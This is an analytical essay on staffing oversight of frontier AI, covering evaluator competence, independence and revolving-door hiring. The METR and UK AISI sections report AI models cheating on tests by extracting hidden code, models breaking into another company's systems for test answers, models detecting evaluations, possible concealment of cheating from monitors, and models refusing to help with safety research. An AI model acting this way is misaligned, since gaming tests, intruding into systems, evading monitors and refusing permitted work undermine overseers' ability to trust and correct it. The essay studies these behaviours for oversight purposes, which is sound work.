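# Competence and independence in staffing the oversight of frontier AI

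## Who evaluates frontier AI models and where they come from

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A small number of outside bodies test the models for dangerous abilities and check the companies' safety claims. These evaluators need the competence to find faults and recognise their importance. They also need independence, meaning freedom from ties that would make them less willing to look for faults or report them. Both are hard to find in the same person, because most people who know how frontier models are made learned it at one of the companies whose models are being tested.

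In April 2026, the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal unit that tests frontier models. The White House pushed him out after four days, according to a Washington Post story by Ian Duncan excerpted in Ben's Bites' *Sources*. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gave his ties to Anthropic as the reason. Burns had reportedly given up Anthropic stock to take the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gave a milder account in which Burns was still going through onboarding when the department settled on someone else, and an official thanked him and spoke only of moving in a different direction.

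Anthropic was in open conflict with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a supply chain risk. So the objection to Burns may have had little to do with the usual worry that a former employee will go easy on an old employer. Officials who saw Anthropic as an adversary might have rejected anyone who had worked there. Either way, the stock made no difference, because giving it up ends a financial interest but doesn't change where a person used to work.

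Chris Fall, who got the post instead, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during the first Trump administration. He resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became acting director while also running the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses the centre. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks.

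By early November it still had none. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carries an Associated Press story in which two former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. On paper the centre remains an independent division of the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could have findings altered or muted in deference to the technology industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Outsiders would have trouble telling which is happening, because the centre no longer publishes its results. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, ordered the halt in June, pending a new classified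 process for reviewing models.

### How a developer trains a frontier model

Burns would have brought experience from inside two developers. Knowing roughly how the companies make a model helps explain why an evaluator might want that experience.

A frontier model is a large neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The first stage of training, pretraining, sets those numbers. Engineers cut an enormous body of text and code into short pieces called tokens. At each position in the text, the network computes a probability for each possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, the error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards zero. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Thousands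 of chips repeat this over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months.

A full training run costs too much to repeat many times, so researchers first use small models to settle most questions, such as which data to keep, how large to make the network, and how fast to adjust the parameters. They fit curves to the results and extrapolate to the full run. Much of what a developer knows comes from these experiments, including the failed ones, and some of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down.

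A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions or carry out instructions. The developer trains it to do so in a second stage, called post-training. In part of this stage, the model learns to imitate good example answers. The rest is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make highly rewarded behaviour more common. The score can come from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology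 Review. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

The scoring procedure used in training is a common source of trouble. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, and a model can earn reward by passing the tests without doing the job, or by giving a wrong answer that pleases a rater. Someone who has designed such procedures has probably watched them fail and has some idea where to look for problems. An evaluator who sees only the finished model has to infer from its behaviour what the training rewarded.

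Before release, the developer adds software around the model: standing instructions, filters that block dangerous requests, and tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its staff may also use the model for some time before the public can, which is one reason not to assess models only at release. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is a more promising way to catch misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) than assessing one model at its public release.

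### What an evaluator does

An evaluation begins when the developer lets the evaluator query the model, often before release. The developer may also provide internal documents or a version without filters. Giving this access is voluntary in the United States. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an executive order that asks developers to submit new models for review but does not make testing mandatory.

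The evaluator next decides which danger to test for and builds tasks that would reveal it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, gives its tasks to people as well as models and scores each task's difficulty by how long the people took. It can then rate a model by the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete. Newsroom America reports that this length doubled every four months. Business Insider, as relayed by the Chinese finance site 金融界 in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), reported that it doubled about every seven months over six years. The figures are compatible if growth has sped up.

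The next step is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to get a model to show the most it can do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the prompt was badly worded, a tool was missing or it had too little time. An evaluator who stops early may therefore call a dangerous model safe.

High scores need checking too. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and gave OpenAI its findings before the model went on sale. The model had cheated repeatedly on the complex tests, in some cases by extracting hidden source code to find the right answer. In July OpenAI disclosed that during testing its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain test answers, and 金融界 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. This behaviour would not have been visible from the success rate alone. People had to work out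 how the model reached its answers and recognise that the method mattered.

In the last step, the evaluator writes a report explaining what the results imply about risk. Developers often have a say in what the public reads. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Evaluators also do work other than testing new models. METR's *Updates* include reviews of developers' own risk reports and three-week attempts to defeat the systems developers use to monitor their AI agents.

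AI could in principle relieve the shortage of people to do this work. METR tested this by asking models to design new evaluations and having its researchers score them. The researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported in November 2026. Models already do much of the coding that an evaluation requires, but for now people have to decide what to test.

### The kinds of overseer

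Governments run some of the bodies that evaluate frontier AI models. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests models and publishes research but cannot block a release. The US centre began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, created at President Biden's direction. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and, according to Stanciuc, moved the emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

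Nonprofits do much of the testing outside government. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and started the group that became METR, at first as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies provide. Its funders include foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute, which is itself an overseer, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Apollo Research began in London in 2023 as a nonprofit and is best known for testing whether models deceive the people who use or supervise them.

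Auditing firms are the least established kind of evaluator. An auditor checks a company's records and controls against a written standard, for a fee the company normally pays, and frontier AI has few agreed standards. That may change, since one bill under discussion in Washington in the summer of 2026 would require large developers to accept third-party safety audits. 金融界 suggests that METR could conduct such audits.

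### Budgets, headcounts and pay

The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News. That puts the UK institute's budget at roughly $80 million. METR, a charity that had about 35 staff in the summer of 2026, reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is about seven times what the US government gives its main body for testing frontier models each year, though donors may pay the commitments out over several years.

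METR still had trouble hiring, even though it was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes told Business Insider that METR would like to be many times larger and could raise the funds, but was constrained mainly by a shortage of talent. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, especially about the internal reasoning of AI systems, and would have welcomed a field ten times the size.

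Other advertisements offer similar pay. METR's *Member of Technical Staff Research* offers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, with more for exceptional candidates. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile commentary on a cyberforensics job, quotes $402,048 to $578,583. At $503,000 each, the US centre's whole budget would pay for about 20 people and leave nothing for computing or rent.

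METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at the top AI companies, but it cannot match their stock. Chris Painter, METR's president, made the same comparison to Business Insider. The difference in stock is significant because developers' valuations have risen so fast, and Anthropic went public in 2026. Painter thought that more company employees might come if a clear system of regulation existed, so money is probably not the only thing holding them back.

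METR's difficulty filling posts at half a million dollars indicates that it is looking for something rare. But it is less certain whether that is experience of training frontier models, which developers' staff in particular have, or research ability of a kind that every technology company also wants.

### Movement in both directions

Public biographies show that several leading evaluators came from developers. At the US centre, Burns had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who led its work on AI safety from 2024, had worked for OpenAI. Fall, Raman and the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from government or universities. Three of the UK institute's best-known research leaders, Geoffrey Irving, Jade Leung and Christopher Summerfield, had worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or both. At METR, Barnes came from OpenAI, and Painter had done part-time contract work for OpenAI.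 Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo, came from academic research.

Six of these eleven people used to work for developers, or seven counting Painter. The sample is small and includes only prominent people, but it suggests a pattern. Most of those who directed technical work had worked at a developer, while three of the four with no such tie held the top administrative post at the US centre. METR's staff look more mixed at lower levels. Some of its researchers joined straight from a degree or from other nonprofits, and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote its May 2026 risk report, came from a grant-making foundation.

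People also leave oversight for developers. Kelly joined Anthropic in 2025. *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (Financial News, 2026) reported that OpenAI appointed Christiano a director of the nonprofit foundation that oversees its business on September 9, 2026. He had earlier worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew. He later sat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, leaving in 2024 to join the US centre, where he designed and ran government tests of the leading companies' models. He remains a senior technical adviser to the government and will recuse himself from work that concerns OpenAI, including evaluations of its models.

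Financial News lists several other moves. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026. Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, became a director of Anthropic in February. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister whose government created the UK institute, advises Anthropic. Matt Clifford joined the company in September after stepping down as chair of a British state research agency.

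These moves do not all raise the same concern. Ball, Liddell and Sunak worked on policy or in high office, and they mainly offer a company knowledge of government and influence over it. Christiano had tested the models himself. Recruiting someone with his record may make a developer safer, and a seat on a board that supervises the business is a plausible way to do that. But the evaluators who remain in government can see that a good reputation with developers might lead to a position at one, and that prospect could influence them even if they have never worked for a company.

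Many of the people best able to find dangerous faults in frontier models learned how by working for the companies whose models they would test, and those companies may well want to hire them again. An overseer that hires these people risks findings biased in a developer's favour, but it may miss dangerous faults without them.

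## Does evaluating a frontier model require having trained one?

Hiring evaluators from developers is worth the risk of bias only if they bring knowledge that overseers need and cannot get anywhere else. One argument holds that they do, and that overlap (the presence in oversight bodies of people who have worked, or expect to work, for a developer) is therefore unavoidable. It has four steps:

1. Sound evaluation of a frontier model needs knowledge that people cannot fully write down.
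2. People gain that knowledge only by training frontier models.
3. Only a few companies train frontier models.
4. So competent overseers must come from those companies.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said on American television in May 2023 that nobody outside the industry knew enough to say what the reasonable limits of AI should be (Hetzner 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*). Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?* also quotes him as saying there was "no one in the government who could get it right".

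The four steps support governments hiring from the companies. They don't support Schmidt's conclusion that the main companies should agree on limits among themselves, because knowing what a technology can do doesn't make a company willing to hold back. Within months, Britain began hiring from the companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, left DeepMind in December 2023 to join the UK institute. The US Commerce Department's short-lived choice of Collin Burns fits the same reasoning.

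Irving once held a version of the argument too. In *Reflections on AISI* (AISI is the UK institute), Irving recalls expecting that most worthwhile safety research would fit better inside a developer, where researchers have more computing power and more access to frontier models. After two years in government, Irving called this "a bad take" and blamed it partly on "AI lab blinders". Only a small part of the work is easier inside a company, such as research that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internals of the most capable models. Irving is well placed to compare the two settings, but the remark concerns safety research in general. Irving also brought years of inside experience to the job, so the remark doesn't show that someone without such experience would have done as well.

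A separate claim, which is much easier to defend, is that overlap is useful whether or not it is necessary. Former insiders know where a developer's problems tend to lie, and developers may be more willing to trust them with unreleased models and internal documents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the developers founded, credits internal teams with deep knowledge of their own systems, and outside assessors with independence, specialised expertise and fresh perspectives. A former insider might bring some of the strengths of both.

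### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in the 1950s and 1960s that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, and for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner to ride. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and thought that scientists rely on it as much as cyclists do.

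In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how laboratories tried to copy a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first run the device in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. The laser was neither large nor expensive, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. Laboratories learned from visits, telephone calls and people who changed jobs. Of the twelve links Collins traced between laboratories, four involved someone moving from one to the other for a long period.

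Even the people who knew how to build the laser could not always identify what that knowledge was. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group tried to follow the equations and found the machining impossible. But another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

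Training a frontier model probably involves a lot of tacit knowledge. An engineer who has watched many runs may recognise a bad one early without being able to state a rule for it. But some of what the laser builders lacked was secret rather than tacit. Scientists told Collins that they would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing, so visitors missed whatever they didn't think to ask. AI developers have much stronger commercial reasons to withhold information this way.

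The difference matters for staffing because a developer can share a secret if it chooses to or the law requires it. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a written guide to setting up the software in which the model works as an agent, so METR didn't need to hire anyone from OpenAI to learn what the guide contained. But an evaluator who depends on asking the right questions gains a lot from having once known the answers, which supports the claim that overlap is useful.

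Collins was also studying how people make a laser, and anyone can see whether a finished laser works. A later case is closer to evaluation because it concerned a measurement. Russian physicists reported how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, but laboratories in Britain and the United States could not reproduce their values, and about 20 years passed before anyone outside Russia did. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins emphasised personal contact between scientists, but also suggested that experimenters could help others repeat their findings by adding a little to their written reports. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) returned to the dispute and called the significance of tacit knowledge moot.

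The sapphire case shows that measuring can take skill that competent outsiders lack. The Western laboratories' failures were poor evidence about sapphire, just as an evaluator's failure to get a model to do something is poor evidence that the model can't do it. So the premise that evaluators need tacit knowledge seems right for at least some of their work. It is harder to say how much they need, because developers' secrecy makes more of the knowledge look tacit than really is.

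### Doing a field's work and judging it

An evaluator could need tacit knowledge without needing to have trained a model. Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, held by people who do a field's work, from interactional expertise, held by people who can follow the work and judge it. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners rather than from books, because a specialist group's way of talking is itself full of tacit knowledge. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) accept that conversation cannot teach anyone to practise a skill, but argue that it can give people an understanding as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements.

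People often evaluate technical work they haven't done themselves. Peer reviewers have rarely done the exact work they review, and the managers of large scientific projects choose between technologies they don't build, as Collins (2016) points out in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*. Committees that settle technical questions spend their meetings talking rather than calculating.

Collins became the main test case. After years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves (faint ripples in space), Collins could not do their calculations or build their apparatus but could argue with them. In 2000, for example, Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project, about whether a 40-metre prototype had taught the physicists enough about noise to justify building detectors four kilometres long. Barish said the prototype had already controlled noise to the level required,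 and the extra length would provide the remaining improvement. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, an arrangement the full-size detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new arrangement might bring noise of its own, though he regarded this as hard engineering work rather than a fundamental obstacle.

Collins could not have built either machine, but he saw a gap between a small test and the full-size case. He had help, though, because a disaffected LIGO scientist raised the objection first. An evaluator of frontier models often has to spot a similar gap.

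Collins and Evans also ran more formal tests, using a version of Turing's imitation game in which people try to pass as members of a group they don't belong to. In one, a gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to a fellow physicist. Nine more physicists then read the answers and tried to pick out Collins. Seven could not tell, and two chose the wrong person. Other games compared groups with different amounts of exposure to each other. Blind people, who spend their lives talking to the sighted, passed as sighted 86 per cent of the time, while sighted people passed as blind 13 per cent of the time. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, concluded that people well socialised in a specialism's language cannot be distinguished from its practitioners by how they use it.

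A second physics test, in 2015, had more comparison groups. Four kinds of reader marked answers to eight questions without knowing who had written them (Collins 2016, *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*). The maximum mark was 32.

| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
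|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| Physicists and astronomers from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

The specialists rated Collins close to themselves. They rated physicists from neighbouring fields barely above social scientists, which casts doubt on the idea that a general background in computer science qualifies a person to evaluate frontier models. The social scientists with no connection to the field gave everyone about the same mark. An overseer staffed by people like them would have trouble telling a developer's good explanation from a bad one.

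These tests have limits. They involved few people, and the organisers of the first physics test banned mathematical questions. All the tests measured how well someone talks about a field, not whether they can find a fault that others have missed. Collins and Evans call the strongest form of their claim, that a person could become as fluent as a practitioner through language alone, a bold conjecture that may be wrong.

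Learning this way is also slow. Collins needed most of a decade of conferences, lunches and emails, even though the physicists were happy to explain their work to an outsider. AI developers, by contrast, forbid their staff to discuss much of what an evaluator would most want to know. Collins also came to like the physicists and their project, so an evaluator who learned the same way might develop some of the loyalty that people worry about in former employees.

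I would be going too far to treat training as the only source of the knowledge; the evidence points to something weaker.

Evaluators do seem to need long and regular contact with people who train large models, which a former employee has already had.

### Who else trains models, and how long the knowledge lasts

Only a few companies train frontier models, but evaluators can learn much of the craft on less capable ones. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. A university group can then practise post-training on it, study its internals, or deliberately produce a model that hides an ability and see whether the usual tests detect it. But outsiders can access closed models only through interfaces that the developer controls, as the British defence think tank RUSI (2026) explains.

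Some public institutions also pretrain models. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, along with its training data and code. The people who built it have seen a large training run from start to finish without working for a frontier developer.

People who learn to train models on public computing will not have seen effects that appear only at the largest scale or with the newest methods. Developers' staff see those effects first because, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out, each major model spends months in internal use before its release. Full-scale reinforcement learning, one of Irving's examples of work that goes best inside a company, is also the hardest part for a university to imitate. A state could train its own experts, as the US Navy did for its reactors, but for now public computing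 teaches people how training works in general, not the latest practice.

People who leave a developer fall behind too. In the 2015 test, Collins marked the physicists down on a question about why a future detector should go underground. His own answer would have been correct ten years earlier, but the physicists had since changed their minds and he had missed it. Collins thought a short conversation could fix most such gaps, but losing touch with the people was worse. When the first gravitational-wave signal arrived in September 2015, he saved emails from 45 people and roughly knew only 20 of them. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. He found it hard to tell how seriously to take emails from people he didn't know.

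AI methods change faster than gravitational-wave physics, so a former employee's knowledge probably goes out of date faster than Collins's did. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, anything its founder, Beth Barnes, had learned about training at OpenAI was about four years old. METR's competence in 2026 must rest mostly on what its staff have done since, on newer recruits and on continuing contact with developers. An overseer that did depend on inside knowledge would have to keep hiring people who had recently left developers.

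### Tasks that need other kinds of expertise

The argument that evaluators need to have trained a frontier model is much stronger for some parts of evaluation than for others, and it is weakest for biological and cyber testing. Evaluators can't ask a model to release a pathogen, so they give it a safer substitute task. *Declare and Justify* (2024) explains that this assumes a model can't do the dangerous task unless it can do the substitute. If there is another way to cause the same harm, a model that fails the substitute may still be dangerous.

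To test whether people could misuse a model, evaluators have to understand the threat as well as a capable attacker would. They can learn that in microbiology laboratories, intelligence agencies and security teams, but not by training language models. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, wants government agencies that understand dangerous pathogens and offensive cyber operations to take part in such tests. AISI makes a similar case in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, arguing that state evaluators can draw on national security information. Both have an interest in saying so, but the developers' own Frontier Model Forum also thinks outside assessors may be particularly helpful in specialised or classified areas.

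Biological testing does need tacit knowledge, such as laboratory technique, but not the kind that developers have. For harm that a model might cause by acting on its own, *Declare and Justify* finds no clear way to justify the substitute task, because the model might use a route that no human attacker would think of. Experience of training models doesn't obviously solve that problem either.

Security is similar. An evaluator who checks whether a thief could copy a model's parameters needs to know how intruders get into networks and how staff get round controls. Banks, armed forces and cloud computing companies employ people who know this. These people would have to learn how a developer arranges its computing, but that would take only weeks or months with the developer's engineers.

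### Elicitation and cheating: METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Elicitation is a more mixed case. Evaluators can learn to write prompts and build tools by using models. Training a model further to bring out an ability takes post-training skill, which people can develop on open-weight models. Former insiders have an advantage because they know roughly how well a developer's own staff can get a model to perform, so they may notice when an outside result is suspiciously low. A developer can make up some of the difference with written guidance, as OpenAI did for METR, but an evaluator with no inside experience has to trust that the guidance is complete.

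METR's June 2026 evaluation shows how much can depend on the next step, which is deciding what a result means. METR's rating by task length is, more exactly, a 50 per cent time horizon, the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

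where h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Few tasks are long enough to pin down the curve for a very capable model, so the estimate can move a long way if a handful of results change from failure to success.

METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would face. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) but left no data for several of the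 most informative long tasks.

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with something it did not do. A good programmer could spot the cheating, and a good statistician could decide how to count it, even if neither had trained a frontier model.

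METR had no reliable number, so it used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI. It concluded from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its rivals, and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgment may well be right, but it relied partly on evidence from OpenAI, whose model METR was testing.

Knowledge of training matters more for METR's other conclusion. The model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, which gave METR some reassurance that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies. METR mentioned that OpenAI had avoided training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If a developer penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. METR therefore expected to worry more if a later model showed far fewer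 faults, because that model might only have become better at evading the monitors.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly learn to detect when they are being evaluated, so evaluators have to work out how those models would behave outside an evaluation.

### Testing for sabotage from outside: the UK institute's case study

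The UK institute addressed this difficulty in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models working as research assistants inside a developer would sabotage AI safety research. The study used four models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Another AI model played the user and simulated the results of the commands the tested model ran.

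For the test to mean much, the setting had to look real to the model. The team wanted to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as Anthropic's staff might use it internally. They intercepted the requests that the public version sent to Anthropic's servers to work out its tools and instructions. Then they asked models to tell transcripts from this imitation apart from transcripts of the institute's own everyday use of Claude Code. On ordinary programming tasks, the best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On the sabotage scenarios, models could still often tell the imitation from real use, because the tasks were unusually sensitive.

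Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automated judge flagged some transcripts, but people read a sample of these and found only false alarms. Usually the model had made a poor choice with a reasonable justification. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 did often refuse to help with safety research that they described as concerning. The team acknowledges that a model might sabotage work only when confident that nobody would catch it, and that the scenarios covered a small part of what a research assistant does. The team also had no access to GPT-5's reasoning, so the fact that GPT-5 never mentioned being tested is weak evidence that it did not suspect a test.

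Most of this work was software engineering, experimental design and careful reading, which people can learn in many places. But the institute compared its imitation with its own use of Claude Code, not with Anthropic's internal use, and a former Anthropic employee would know how much the two uses differ. Anthropic could also have told the institute this, so inside experience partly substitutes for disclosure here, as it does with elicitation.

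### Training records and company decisions

The case for requiring training experience is strongest when evaluators have to read training records. If a new model behaves much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, it may have improved or it may have learned to hide its faults. To tell which, an evaluator would want to know what the developer rewarded and penalised, when the bad behaviour disappeared, and what changed in training at that point. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test cannot settle this question, because answering it requires deep access to internal systems.

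Access alone would not be enough. The records of a large reinforcement learning run include reward scores over time, samples of the model's attempts, changes to the scoring procedure, and notes on how engineers responded to problems. Someone who has run such training knows what a normal record looks like and which files ought to exist. A person with only interactional expertise could follow an engineer's explanation of a log, but would be less likely to notice that a log was missing. No published experiment seems to have compared former insiders and outsiders examining the same records, so this is a judgement based on what the work involves.

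Reviewers of a company's decisions ask whether it followed its own safety policy, who had the power to delay a release, and whether anyone overruled a warning for commercial reasons. Auditors, lawyers and accident investigators do this kind of work in other industries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors who combine deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance with freedom from commercial and political influence. No single auditor needs all of that expertise, because an auditing firm can spread it across its staff. The paper also notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that make it.

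Former insiders would help such a review because they know how a developer really makes decisions and whose objections people there take seriously. Collins found this kind of knowledge the hardest to recover once he had lost touch. But it applies mainly to one company, and it goes out of date whenever the people in charge change.

Not every competent overseer has to come from a developer, because a team can divide the work. Most members of an evaluation team could be biologists, security specialists, programmers, statisticians and auditors who have never worked for a developer. The team would also need a few people with recent experience of large-scale reinforcement learning, mainly to read training records and to recognise when a clean result is suspicious. For now, nearly all of those people will come from the companies under review. Their colleagues could do little to check how they interpreted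 the most important evidence, so any bias they had could do more damage than their small number suggests.

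## What independence means for an evaluator

A few insiders may have to interpret evidence that nobody else on their team can check, so it matters what could bias them. An evaluator can depend on a developer without holding its shares or earning a salary from it, though people usually think of those ties first. The usual remedies are disclosure (telling others about a tie), selling shares, and recusal (standing aside from work that the tie could affect), and how well they work depends on the tie.

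### Ties and what removes them

An evaluator can have financial ties to a developer through shares, fees or free services. Giving up shares, as Collin Burns reportedly did with Anthropic stock, removes the interest they create. Disclosing them only lets others take that interest into account. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that former employees of private companies may struggle to sell shares at short notice, and that an auditor can own part of a listed developer through an index fund. It recommends that a lead auditor hold no shares directly in the company under audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs.

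An auditing firm that depends on a developer's fees has no investment to sell, and it could recuse itself only by turning down the work. A contract can make payment independent of the result, but the firm may still hope for the next contract. Financial auditors therefore monitor how much of their income comes from one client, typically against a benchmark of 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. Frontier AI has so few developers that a specialist firm would struggle to stay below that benchmark. If it audited five of them for equal fees and did nothing else, each would supply 20 per cent of its income. Many existing assessors are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says this makes them vulnerable to such dependence. METR avoids such fees but relies on free model access. It can disclose that arrangement, but would find it hard to work without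 it.

Evaluators can't divest themselves of a past job as they could of shares, but they can recuse themselves from work involving the old employer. Recusal works well when that employer is one company among hundreds, but Burns had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and recusal from both would have kept him out of much of the centre's most important work. The hope of a future job is harder to deal with because there may be nothing to disclose yet. Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Officials can recuse themselves once they start talking to a company, but they may have thought of it as a possible employer for years. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests a cooling-off period before evaluators may join a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. This weakens the incentive to go easy on a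 future employer, but it also makes evaluators harder to recruit.

When an evaluator needs a developer's permission to test a model, everyone in the evaluator's organisation shares that dependence. METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol before it went on sale only because OpenAI allowed it to. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, say that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. Disclosing the dependence lets readers take it into account. Selling shares doesn't help, and neither does recusal, because any colleague who took over would depend on the same permission. Only a right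 of access that the developer can't withdraw would remove the dependence.

Evaluators often become friends with the people they need to learn from, as Harry Collins did with the physicists. Recusal can work when an evaluator has a spouse or close friend at the developer, but not when they have a general liking for a few hundred people there, and disclosing that liking would tell readers very little. Charnock and colleagues propose rotating evaluators, though each newcomer then has to learn the developer's systems from scratch. They also suggest that colleagues who don't work on site review the findings.

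Sharing a developer's assumptions is a problem somewhere between a lack of independence and a lack of competence. Kalkar and colleagues complain that plans for independent evaluation concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect harms that arise where organisations use AI, for example in screening job applicants. Whether or not they are right about the priorities, an evaluator who learned at a developer which dangers are serious might never think of looking for others. People can't disclose assumptions they haven't noticed, and selling shares or recusing themselves doesn't correct those assumptions. An overseer's only remedy is to add people with different ones.

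### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish independence of mind, meaning that nothing improper affects an auditor's judgement, from independence in appearance. The *Code of Ethics* (2026) of ICAEW, a British accountancy body, asks members to apply a "reasonable and informed third party" test. Under the fuller wording in IESBA's international *Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2012), the accountant considers what such a person would conclude after weighing all the facts available at the time.

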